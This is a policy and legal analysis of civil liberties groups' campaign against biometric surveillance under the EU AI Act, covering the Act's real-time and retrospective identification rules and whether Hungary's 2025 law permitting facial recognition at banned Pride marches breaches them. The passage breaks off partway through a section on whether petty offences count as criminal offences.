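# The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Liberties on biometric surveillance under the EU AI Act

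## The organisations and the technology they want banned

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (Társaság a Szabadságjogokért, TASZ) is a human rights organisation in Budapest. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) is a network of TASZ and similar national groups that campaigns on EU law. Both oppose the use of facial recognition to watch people in public places. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, negotiated between 2021 and 2024, bans police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with three exceptions. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed facial recognition for every petty offence (szabálysértés, the category below crimes), including attendance at a banned Pride march. The dispute over that law became a test of the EU's ban.

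### TASZ, Liberties and the Brussels campaign

According to TASZ, people who had worked for the rights of psychiatric patients founded it in 1994 on the model of the American Civil Liberties Union. It takes no money from the state or political parties and relies on foundation grants and private donations. It monitors legislation, brings lawsuits meant to set precedents (strategic litigation) and gives free legal aid. Rights CoLab's *Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ)* reports that it answered more than 5,000 requests in 2020. In its early years, TASZ could often persuade legislators directly. After 2010, under governments it describes as autocratic, it concluded that it could no longer rely on legislation and the courts alone. That experience gives TASZ an evident reason to want limits that a national parliament cannot repeal.

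Liberties has its headquarters in Berlin and a presence in Brussels, and its *About us* lists member organisations in fifteen EU countries, including Hungary. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a separate network of more than fifty groups that work on rights online. EDRi's *Our Network* lists TASZ as an affiliate, the first step towards full membership, but does not list Liberties. EDRi normally expects affiliates to become members within two years, which suggests that TASZ joined fairly recently.

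EDRi started the campaign Reclaim Your Face, which seeks a ban on what it calls biometric mass surveillance, the monitoring of people's faces or bodies in public without individual suspicion. Groups from Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, Czechia and Serbia announced its launch together with EDRi and the digital rights organisation Access Now. Liberties joined as a core partner shortly before the campaign opened a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that obliges the European Commission to respond if a million people sign. Reuters' *EU civil rights groups want ban on biometric surveillance* (2021) dates the opening to 17 February 2021. By May 2022 Reclaim Your Face had 71,000 supporters, far short of the million, but it had won over several leading members of the European Parliament.

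TASZ is missing from the campaign's list of lead organisations and partners, and the signatures under the joint letters show a similar pattern. Neither organisation signed EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), the January letter that set out an early form of the demand. Liberties signed the next four major appeals and TASZ signed none of them:

- Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021), an April letter to the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders;
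- Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, a worldwide call from June 2021;
- Reclaim Your Face's *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), a letter from 53 organisations;
- Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which 150 organisations backed in July 2023 as the final negotiations began.

TASZ signed two statements in its own name during the later part of the negotiations. Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* concerned the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, not biometrics. In Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance* of September 2023, TASZ, Liberties and more than a hundred other groups called on police, other authorities and companies to stop using facial recognition to watch publicly accessible spaces. A member can leave the signing to its network, so a missing signature does not prove that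 TASZ stayed out of the work. But the public record indicates that TASZ worked on biometrics in Brussels mainly through Liberties.

### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition system starts with a picture, such as a passport photograph or a frame of video. Software finds the face and converts its features into a biometric template, a string of numbers that represents it. The software then compares the template with others in a database and scores how alike each pair is. The operator can count scores above a threshold as matches, or have the software rank the stored faces and return the closest few. Hungary's procedure for petty offences returns the closest five. A ranking without a threshold produces candidates even when the person in the picture is not in the database, so the top result is a lead for an investigator to check. *Beyond the Face* (Perkov, Adamović and colleagues,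 2023) accordingly defines biometric identification as "predicting" who someone is.

Verification compares one face with one template, as when a phone checks its owner's face to unlock or a passport gate checks a traveller against the chip in the passport. Identification compares one face with many templates, as when police look for a match on a watchlist or in a national register. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, calls identification "remote" only if the system can scan several people and they may not know about it. This definition excludes an airport kiosk that travellers step up to after enrolling beforehand. It covers ceiling cameras that scan everyone in the terminal to pick out those who did not enrol, and software that police run over a video of a demonstration.

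In real-time biometric identification, capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, so an officer can stop a person who is still in the street. In retrospective use, police search material that they or others recorded earlier. The AI Act bans only police use of the real-time kind and treats retrospective use as high-risk. EDRi sees no meaningful difference between them for human rights, and thinks retrospective searches can be worse because they let an authority reconstruct where someone went and whom they met over months or years. The distinction still has some merit, because a live alert can lead to a stop before anyone has had time to check it. A delayed search leaves time for a check or a judge's approval, though whether either happens depends on the rules around the search.

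Facial recognition software can produce mostly false alerts even when its vendor reports a low error rate. In an invented example, 100,000 people walk past police cameras, the watchlist holds 1,000 faces, and the software wrongly declares a match in one comparison out of a million. That makes 100 million comparisons and about 100 false matches. If 50 people on the watchlist are in the crowd and the software recognises 90 percent of them, it finds 45. Of the roughly 145 alerts, 100, or 69 percent, point to the wrong person, because almost everyone in the crowd is somebody the police are not looking for.

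A watchlist ten times as long would produce about 1,000 false matches at the same threshold. EDRi is referring to this effect when it warns that misidentifications grow with the database. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the software would then miss more of the people police want to find. The tool can still be useful, because an officer who compares the two pictures will discard many of the false alerts. The harm depends heavily on how often someone acts on the rest.

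TASZ's article *Surveilled but not consulted*, apparently from January 2021, reports that one Hungarian secret service's system produced 6,000 matches in 2018, which led to 209 identity checks and four arrests. That is about one check for every 29 matches and one arrest for every 52 checks. Few matches led to an arrest, but this does not show how many were wrong, since officers may have had other reasons not to act.

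### The dispute over police use

Police can use such a tool to identify an unknown suspect from a picture. Without it, an investigator has to show the picture to colleagues and witnesses or search through photographs by hand, and the public expects results from forces with limited staff. Liberties explains the demand less charitably, saying that politicians think the devices are cheaper than officers and that buying them lets a government tell voters it is doing something about crime. Police need the tool most when a life is at stake or the suspect is dangerous, and the exceptions in the AI Act reflect this.

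In *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues (2021) sorted the political positions into active promotion, support with safeguards, a moratorium and an outright ban. They wrote for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, which includes prominent supporters of a ban, but they also recorded police arguments. After Brussels airport acquired four facial recognition cameras for its police in 2017, the head of Belgium's federal police compared them with number-plate readers, which were already legal. The argument failed at the time, and the country's police supervisory body found that the trial did not meet the conditions for lawful use. The comparison has some force, since both devices check passers-by against a list, but people can avoid number-plate readers by not driving. Support with safeguards also has advocates in Hungary.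 *A mesterséges intelligencia adatvédelmi szempontjai* (2020), an article in a Hungarian law-enforcement journal, concludes that AI can strengthen public and national security, but only if the authorities respect citizens' rights.

The campaigners' first argument concerns anonymity. To find one wanted person in a street, cameras have to scan every passing face, and people can refuse only by staying away. EDRi infers that no remote search in a public place is truly targeted. A defender of police use can accept that everyone is scanned but dispute that conclusion, arguing that passers-by lose little if the system immediately deletes the facial templates of those who match nobody. This reply is reasonable for a live watchlist but much weaker where police keep the footage, because they can later search for anyone in it.

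The organisations also argue that biometric surveillance can discourage protest. People who expect the state to identify them may stay away from a demonstration, an effect lawyers call "chilling". TASZ cites a demonstration in Russia that people could join only through a gate with facial recognition. The 2022 letter to the European Parliament adds Serbia and Hong Kong, and notes that fear of the technology has sometimes been enough to deter people. These examples show pressure on protesters but do not measure how many people stayed at home, and the size of the effect in an EU democracy remains uncertain. The effect is plausible even without police abuse, because a lawful search of lawfully recorded footage could also deter people, especially where the protest is itself unlawful.

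Discrimination arises both from the software's errors and from the choice of which neighbourhoods and gatherings to watch. According to TASZ, the software recognises women and people of colour less accurately than white men, so wrong matches fall more heavily on groups that police already stop more often. TASZ cites a client of the American Civil Liberties Union whom police arrested in front of his family and held for 30 hours because of a false match. It also reports that police in Detroit used the technology almost exclusively against Black people, with an error rate of 96 percent. That figure is presumably the share of returned matches that were wrong, which can be very high even when errors in single comparisons are rare, as the example of the crowd shows. Better software would weaken the argument about errors but not the one about where the technology is used.

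TASZ calls continuous monitoring a bigger danger than inaccuracy, and better software would increase that danger, since a system that recognises everyone correctly gives a government a fuller record of people's lives. The campaigners expect such systems to spread beyond their first purpose, and there is some evidence for this. Ragazzi and colleagues describe a trial in Rotterdam in which street lamps with cameras and microphones were supposed to detect burglars' behaviour without recording individual characteristics. During the trial the local police expressed an interest in access to the cameras, and the equipment stayed in place after the trial ended in March 2021. The police's interest does not amount to a new use, and a legislature can limit the purposes of such systems by statute, but a later legislature can widen them again when the cameras are already installed.

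EU data protection law already restricts the use of biometric data, but the signatories of the 2021 letter to Reynders argued that it leaves gaps. Companies and public bodies rely on supposed consent, and police may process such data where it is "strictly necessary", a test that the signatories thought national authorities applied badly. They cited Como in Italy, where campaigners got a facial recognition system shut down, after which Turin introduced the same use. This is evidence of weak enforcement, and a government could fairly reply that the remedy is to enforce the law better. With a flat prohibition, however, campaigners would not have to dispute necessity in each city.

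The two sides differ most over safeguards. Those who signed the 2021 worldwide call, including Liberties, held that no technical or legal safeguard could ever fully remove the threat. That is probably true, but it is also true of wiretaps and house searches, which democracies permit. The case for a total ban therefore also depends on the benefits being small. Perkov and colleagues report that they found no example of biometric mass surveillance keeping people safe. But they are campaigners, and they complain that authorities disclose very little about these systems, so their search could easily have missed successes. Still, governments that keep their results secret cannot easily use them to defend the technology.

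### TASZ's position in 2020

TASZ began closer to supporting the technology with safeguards. On 27 February 2020, Ádám Remport presented on the use of facial recognition for national security. His slides, *Az arcfelismerő rendszerek nemzetbiztonsági célú alkalmazásának garanciális kérdései* (2020), do not name his employer. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #92 Eyes on the Watchers* lists him as a TASZ lawyer at a later conference, but that does not show where he worked in 2020, so the talk is best read as his own reasoning.

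Remport started from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which extends private life into public places and requires any interference with it to be necessary and proportionate. He argued that whether facial recognition is proportionate depends on how the authorities set it up. One-to-one verification intrudes less than one-to-many identification, and a single check less than mass tracking. The accuracy and origin of the database and the purpose of the search also matter. Effective protection has to balance any remaining intrusion. On this approach, software that is acceptable at a passport gate can be unacceptable over a city square.

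TASZ's own article from about a year later agrees with him in substance. TASZ granted that facial recognition may have benefits for law enforcement and national security. It also reported on an investigation by Hungary's data protection authority, which TASZ had requested in 2019. The authority found that the secret service used the technology in individual cases, within limits of time and place, and that there had been no mass surveillance so far. TASZ asked legislators for a precise and transparent legal framework, drawn up with civil society, but not for a ban.

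By September 2023 it was calling on authorities to stop biometric surveillance of public spaces and of migrants. The change is smaller than it looks, because the call did not cover one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone. But a proportionality test, unlike a ban, needs someone independent to apply it. Remport's slides describe a country without such a person, where no judge approved secret surveillance in advance, no outside body reviewed it effectively afterwards, and the people concerned never learned of it. He warned that only the secret services' own restraint kept them from using facial recognition more intrusively than they needed to. He concluded that outside authorisation and public debate were needed, though the same facts are also a fair argument for a ban.

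## The negotiations of 2021 to 2024 and the final text

Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on its wording. In the AI Act negotiations, the campaigners wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in public places. Parliament's version of June 2023 came closest to that ban, but the governments then secured exceptions for police and kept retrospective use legal.

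### The Commission's proposal and the May 2022 letter

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained a ban, then numbered Article 5(1)(d), but it covered only real-time use by police and had exceptions. In May 2022 Liberties and 52 other organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and asked them to extend the ban to companies and all public bodies, include retrospective use, and remove the exceptions. The free expression group Article 19 (2022) published the letter.

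The signatories thought the proposal could make things worse. In their view, data protection law already prohibited much of what the exceptions described, so a ban with exceptions would in practice give police a legal basis they lacked. They also asked for a definition of "remote" much like the one EDRi later gave in its guide for lawmakers, and said warning notices should make no difference, because otherwise an operator could put up a sign and argue that everyone who walked past had known about the scan.

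The campaigners had some political support by then. In a 2021 resolution, Parliament had called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. Italy had introduced a moratorium on public facial recognition, and Germany's coalition government wanted an EU-wide ban. But the resolution was non-binding, and most governments did not share the German position.

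### The Council's position of December 2022

The Council agreed its text on 6 December 2022. In its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), it argued that real-time identification is strictly necessary for certain police objectives and that police "should therefore be exceptionally allowed" to use it. The Council also excluded national security from the whole Act and added protection for confidential police data. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, called the result a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights.

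The governments' argument is serious, because if a live search is the only quick way to find an abducted child, an absolute ban would stop the police even when a judge would approve the search. But police can use such a system in an emergency only if the state has already bought the software and connected the cameras. An exception meant for rare cases can therefore lead to permanent equipment, and the campaigners fear how it will later be used.

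heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that calls for a general ban did not persuade most governments. AlgorithmWatch, which had lobbied the German government, listed the gaps in the Council's ban in *The Council's general approach on the AI Act*, a piece for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre: companies, public authorities other than police, searches of stored footage, and anything a government called national security. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, thought the Council had weakened even the Commission's real-time ban.

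France apparently pushed hardest for the exceptions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* summarises an investigation which concluded that France had led a campaign by several governments, including those of Hungary, Italy and Sweden, to let police and border agencies bypass the ban.

CDT Europe also offered a narrower alternative to a total ban. According to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*, it wanted to prohibit police from untargeted use of facial recognition on crowds. The ban would have depended on whom police were looking for, while the institutions kept arguing about whether the search was live.

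### Parliament's text of June 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi wrote in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) that the position prohibited all live and most retrospective identification in public spaces. Shortly before the vote, the centre-right European People's Party had tried and failed to overturn the committees' agreement on biometric surveillance.

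Writing for Liberties in *EU AI Act*, Reich and Day called the text "a victory for human rights". They explained that police could still search recordings, but only to investigate severe offences and with a judge's approval. They also welcomed the bans on emotion recognition by police and on building databases of facial images collected from social media or CCTV without authorisation.

Despite their praise, Reich and Day objected that the Act left systems outside its high-risk and prohibited categories almost unregulated. They also regretted that MEPs had refused to let public interest organisations represent people in complaints about AI systems, a refusal that matters to groups that litigate, such as TASZ.

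Liberties accepted Parliament's text as a success although it fell short of the 2022 demands. In September 2023 it nevertheless signed Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a statement that repeated those demands in full. The signatories called for a ban on real-time and retrospective identification in publicly accessible spaces "by all actors, without exception", including in border areas and around migration detention centres. They also asked the negotiators to reject the Council's national security exemption and to require police to register their high-risk systems in a public database. TASZ did not sign the statement but joined the worldwide call against facial recognition that month.

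### The December 2023 deal

By then Parliament and the Council were negotiating directly. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said Parliament wanted a "hard ban" in public places while Council members wanted national security exemptions, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*. In November civil society groups appealed again to the governments, in ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), for a full ban.

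On 9 December 2023 the negotiators reached a deal that allowed police to use real-time identification under conditions. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described this as a departure from the full ban that Parliament had supported in June. None of the campaigners' three demands from May 2022 was met. The ban still covered only law enforcement and only real-time use, and the exceptions remained. The campaigners did gain procedural limits on the exceptions and some rules for retrospective searches.

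According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. Before the final agreement, Austria had stated that the exceptions to the real-time ban were "too far-reaching" and, in its view, not a proportionate interference with fundamental rights.

### What Article 5(1)(h) allows

The ban is now in Article 5(1)(h) and has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, police may use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

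- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a person suspected of a listed offence, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

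The list in the European Commission's *Annex II* has sixteen entries, including terrorism, murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. An offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, so a listed offence punishable by one to five years in prison qualifies even if most offenders receive less than four.

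An offence has to meet both conditions, so a parliament cannot bring a minor offence under the exception just by raising the penalty. The European Commission's *Recital 33*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the threshold as a way to ensure that the offence is serious enough. But the recital leaves the definition of each offence to national law, so a government could widen the exception by defining sabotage very broadly, unless the courts stopped it.

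Real-time use by police for any of the three purposes is legal only if the member state has passed a law authorising it. The law must specify which purposes and offences it covers, and the state must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. The state may authorise fewer uses than the Act permits, or none, and it may pass stricter laws.

The police then have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the time, area and people covered to what is strictly necessary. Police must also notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority,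 which supervises AI systems, of each use. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the software's output alone.

In an urgent case, police can start using the system without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* reproduces the test for urgency, which is that obtaining authorisation beforehand must be effectively and objectively impossible. If the authority refuses, police must stop using the system at once and delete all the data and results. The urgent procedure protects people less than a judge's prior decision does, because deletion cannot undo a stop or an arrest.

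Police may also register the system later in an urgent case, but the Act does not let them postpone the impact assessment. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for campaigners, wrongly claims that police can postpone both, which makes the safeguard seem somewhat weaker than it is.

The exceptions may be narrower still, because the Act lets police use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". EDRi and the legal scholar Douwe Korff infer that police must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out scanning a crowd to see who is in it. Their reading is convincing for open-ended searches, but less convincing where police have a suspect's picture and no name, because the exception for suspects expressly mentions identification as well as location.

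### The weaker rules for retrospective use

The Act treats retrospective identification as high-risk and regulates police use of it in Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Police may use it for any criminal offence, regardless of the sentence it carries. When they search for a suspect or a convicted person, they need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review.

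| | Real-time use | Retrospective use |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects police may search for | Suspects of sixteen types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Suspects of any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | Before each use, or requested within 24 hours in urgent cases | Requested before use or within 48 hours, but not needed for the initial identification of a suspect |
| National authorising law | Required by the Act | Not required by Article 26(10) |
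| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, with a longer period for existing systems |

The exemption for initial identification is broad. It applies when police try to identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. In a typical case, police compare a shop camera's picture of an unknown thief with a database. This is probably among the most common uses of the technology, and the Act does not require anyone outside the police to approve it.

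Article 26(10) still restricts police use of retrospective biometric identification. Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific criminal offence, and police must record it in the case file. They may never use the system in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. As with real-time use, police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output, and member states may adopt stricter laws.

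EDRi's guide says that retrospective use is "de-facto banned" until a state has adapted its national law. This seems too optimistic. The duty to pass an authorising law appears in Article 5, which concerns real-time use, and Article 26(10), which covers retrospective use, contains nothing similar. Police must still comply with data protection law, whether or not the AI Act's own rules are in force.

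The rules for retrospective use are not yet in force, though EDRi expected them in mid-2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, set a fixed date of 2 December 2027 for the category that includes biometric systems. The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures, and stated that they did not intend to reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

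For systems already in use before that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A police force with an older system could therefore search recordings for six years after the Act entered into force without having to meet Article 26(10). The amendment did not move the start date of the real-time ban, so until August 2030 the Act restricts a search with such a system heavily if it is classified as real-time and hardly at all if it is classified as retrospective.

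### The campaigners' verdict

In its May 2024 guide, EDRi described the Act as largely disappointing and the biometric bans as "full of holes". By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the three exceptions to the real-time ban narrow. Both descriptions are defensible, since the exceptions cover few situations but allow police to scan everyone present when one arises.

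The final Act was a clear step back from what Liberties had said it valued in Parliament's text. The real-time ban gained exceptions. Retrospective searches no longer required a severe offence, and an administrative authority could approve them instead of a judge. Police could still use emotion recognition. The Act kept the ban on untargeted collection of facial images and the duty to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses by public authorities.

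EDRi's most serious charge is that the Act moves towards legalising live facial recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. EDRi also knew of no data protection authority that had authorised police to use it. A government that wants the technology can now copy the exceptions into national law and present them as EU-approved. The signatories of the 2022 letter had predicted this danger.

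Defenders of the Act can reply that no EU-wide ban existed before, and that it sets a minimum level of protection in every member state. Police who use live facial recognition without an authorising law now break a specific prohibition, so campaigners need not dispute necessity in each city. National parliaments cannot authorise its use beyond the three purposes. EDRi accepts much of this. It calls the real-time rules "a ceiling, not a floor", meaning that states may allow less surveillance than the Act permits but not more. This limit on surveillance is the minimum protection that defenders describe, so the two sides largely agree about what the law does.

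The reply is strongest in a country whose parliament passes no authorising law. Elsewhere the Act's value depends on whether someone enforces its limits. EDRi said, for example, that police use of real-time identification to monitor a demonstration or control access to it would fall outside the exceptions and always be illegal. This example soon became relevant to Hungary.

The Act also has gaps that no national safeguard for police would close. It does not apply to national security, and The Good Lobby warns that police could invoke this exemption to monitor political protests. This concern is real in Hungary, where the secret services already use facial recognition and Remport found almost no outside control over them. The ban on real-time identification does not cover companies either. EDRi argues that the Act treats use by companies as already prohibited, because a recital mentions that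 data protection authorities have banned it in the past. But mentioning past bans does not create a general prohibition, so campaigners would still have to rely on data protection law in each case.

### Is the line between real-time and retrospective use arbitrary?

The campaigners' main objection to the Act's structure is that it treats the same technology differently depending on when police run the search, even though the cameras, the database and the people filmed can be identical. Demonstrators lose their anonymity just as completely if police identify them the next morning instead of on the spot. To prevent evasion, the Act counts searches made after a short delay as real-time, but a long enough delay still changes the category, and police can choose to wait that long.

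The distinction between live and retrospective use has some basis. Retrospective searches leave time to check a match, and many are much narrower than any live search. If police have a picture of a robber's face from a recording, they only have to compare that one face with a database. A ban on all retrospective use would also end such searches, though the campaigners' case against them is considerably weaker than their case against scanning crowds.

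The distinction between live and retrospective searches does not separate narrow searches from broad ones, because scanning a recording of a whole march intrudes on as many people as scanning it live would. CDT Europe's proposal to ban untargeted use would have dealt with this better, if the law defined "targeted" strictly. Parliament's version would also have reduced the problem by limiting retrospective searches to severe offences.

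There is little sign that the EU will change the bans soon. The European Commission's first yearly review of them, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), reports that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list and pointed out that there was hardly any experience with the bans so far. The Commission marked several topics for further monitoring, including emotion recognition, but not a ban on retrospective identification.

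Once Article 26(10) applies, its rule against untargeted use will, for now, be the main protection against a broad retrospective search. The rule requires a link to a criminal offence, a proceeding, a threat or a missing person. It protects people at a lawful demonstration well, because most of them have done nothing that police could investigate. If a state makes attendance itself a criminal offence, the protection is much weaker, because police could then claim a link to an offence for every face in the crowd.

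## Hungary's 2025 facial recognition law tested against the ban

TASZ, Liberties and two partner organisations argued that Hungary's March 2025 law violates Article 5(1)(h). The law permits police to run searches both during a march and the next day, and the argument is convincing only for searches during the march.

### What Act III changed

Members of the governing majority submitted the bill on 17 March, as Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025) reports, and parliament passed it within a day. The vote was 136 to 27, according to *Control over all* by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation. The main provisions took effect on 15 April.

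The Hungarian Parliament's *Act III of 2025* (2025) forbids assemblies that breach the child protection law, which since 2021 has restricted minors' access to content that depicts or promotes homosexuality or gender reassignment. Police may ban an assembly if they have valid grounds to assume it will breach this rule. People commit a petty offence if they join such an assembly after its announcement and stay once police there have told them it is prohibited.

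The warning matters because police have to prove that a person heard it and stayed. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Q&A* (2025), which TASZ helped to write, puts the fine at 6,500 to 200,000 forints (about €500). On-the-spot fines can be up to 65,000 forints, or 90,000 for a repeated offence. Offenders cannot do community service or go into confinement instead of paying. The state collects unpaid fines like taxes and spends the money on child protection. Marchers cannot lawfully wear masks to avoid the cameras, because covering one's face at an assembly is a crime.

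The facial recognition clause applies far beyond Pride. Police could already use the technology in criminal investigations and, from 2024, for petty offences punishable by confinement, according to the *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), which TASZ, the Helsinki Committee and the LGBTQI organisation Háttér Society sent to the United Nations. Act III removed the confinement condition, so courts and authorities can now use facial recognition for any petty offence, including jaywalking, if they do not know who committed it.

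### How police search the register

Hungary's facial image register stores templates instead of photographs. The bill that created it, the Hungarian Parliament's *törvény az arcképelemzési nyilvántartásról és az arcképelemző rendszerről* (2015), specifies that nobody can reconstruct the picture from a template. The templates come from identity cards, passports, driving licences, and criminal and asylum records. The register must therefore cover most adults, whether or not police have dealt with them. Each template has a connection code that police can use to find the person's picture in the original database.

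In the expert procedure under Section 12 of the facial recognition law, police send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Experts there search the register, and a result counts as a match only if two experts independently agree. *Still Image Face Recognition in Hungary* (Gárdonyi, 2020), a policing journal article, adds that the experts do not know whose picture they are examining or why. At that time they had eight working days to answer, or 24 hours or three hours in certain urgent cases. Police could hardly use this procedure to identify someone during a march.

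Automatic comparison under Section 12/A is much faster because no forensic expert takes part. Police connect directly to the system and submit a picture, and the software returns the codes of the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of the five, if any, is the suspect.

This procedure may have grown out of street checks. Gárdonyi reports that from May 2020 the law allowed police to use the register to identify people during police measures, so that officers would have to take fewer people to a station. The software for this was still being developed, separately from the experts' work. Police now use automatic comparison for identity checks as well as petty offences, which suggests its designers wanted answers within minutes.

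TASZ's documents differ on who operates the system. Liberties' *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, which TASZ co-wrote, names the forensic institute, while the submission to the United Nations names the Ministry of Energy. Gárdonyi wrote in 2020 that the Ministry of Interior operated it and the institute did the analysis. The sources may be referring to different jobs, since an amendment in the Hungarian Parliament separated the body that keeps the register from the one that analyses pictures. The Ministry of Energy could have taken over the technical operation later. Which body is responsible matters to anyone who wants to complain about a search.

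### Can police identify people during the march?

In May 2025 TASZ, Liberties, EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published a joint legal analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition ...*. They argued that the system can identify people while they are still at a march, that policing petty offences counts as law enforcement, and that none of the AI Act's exceptions applies.

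The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Liberties base their argument about speed on Section 12/A. As they understand the law, police can open petty offence proceedings on the spot and may already have a direct connection to the facial recognition system when a demonstration begins. Officers usually film assemblies, so they can submit a still from the video immediately, and the law does not require them to wait until the crowd has dispersed.

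The groups admitted that they had inferred this practice from legislation, and they asked the police and the Commission's AI Office for information to confirm it. They were less careful in a letter to the Commission. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* quotes the letter as stating that the technology's use against protesters "constitutes real-time remote biometric identification", but the groups had shown only that police could use it that way.

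Much depends on when police submit the image. Suppose they announce by loudspeaker that a march is prohibited, and at 3 p.m. a camera films a woman who stays. An officer could submit a still of her face at 3.10 and recognise her among the five candidates, or submit the same still the next afternoon. The register, the candidates and the fine would be the same in both cases.

Under paragraph 310 of the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a delay is significant enough to make a search retrospective "at least" when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. The guidelines also count a search as retrospective when police film everyone entering a concert and run the software afterwards to find an offender. A search for the woman the next day is retrospective, because she has certainly left by then. A search ten minutes after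 filming is most likely real-time, because she is probably still marching and an officer could walk up and stop her.

The answer depends on what "the place" means, because a march moves and the woman may have walked more than half a kilometre in ten minutes. If it means the street corner with the camera, police could avoid the ban by waiting for the crowd to reach the next corner. If it means the march, she has not left. Reading it as the march is better, because the Act counts short delays as real-time to prevent this kind of evasion. The guidelines also describe real-time systems as a means of reacting quickly and following people's movements.

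The words "at least" mean that a delay is significant once the person has probably left, but could also be significant earlier. Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues overlook this in a companion analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, and treat every search as real-time unless the person has probably left. If a vigil lasts all day, they would count a search six hours after filming as real-time, but the guidelines don't settle whether it is. A court could also depart from the guidelines. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that they are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

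Hungary would have a weak defence in arguing that its system analyses single still images. Gárdonyi distinguishes the system from a video-based one run by the Special Service for National Security, and Liberties accepts that the police system works with stills. However, Szabo (2024), writing in a Hungarian law journal, notes that the Act defines remote biometric identification by its function, not its technology. According to the guidelines, even a picture that police secretly take with a phone and submit for an immediate search may fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances. Police who film a demonstration of hundreds of people with body cameras also meet the condition that identification be "remote".

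Police could probably not identify a whole crowd before it dispersed. If an officer needs one minute to review the five candidates for each face, reviewing 10,000 marchers would take about 167 hours. Zsiros (2025), in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, reports that experts questioned whether the administration had the technical resources to monitor the march at all. Police could still identify a few dozen people, however, and the ban does not require a minimum number.

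A Commission spokesperson also told Zsiros that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used the software in real time or after the event. Brando Benifei, the Italian MEP who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, called the Hungarian plan illegal and said that police could not use biometric cameras to identify peaceful protesters without a link to serious crimes. Tamás Lattmann, a Hungarian expert on EU law, agreed.

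That is correct for live identification, but it leaves out the retrospective searches that Parliament accepted in the final deal. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance* quotes a more cautious statement from Benifei, that the law "appears to enable" real-time surveillance at Pride. His wording fits the available evidence better.

### Is a petty offence a criminal offence?

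The ban covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines as work on criminal offences and criminal penalties, including protection against threats to public security. The groups' case is most contestable on whether a petty offence counts as a criminal offence. If it does not, police could identify marchers live without breaching Article 5(1)(h).

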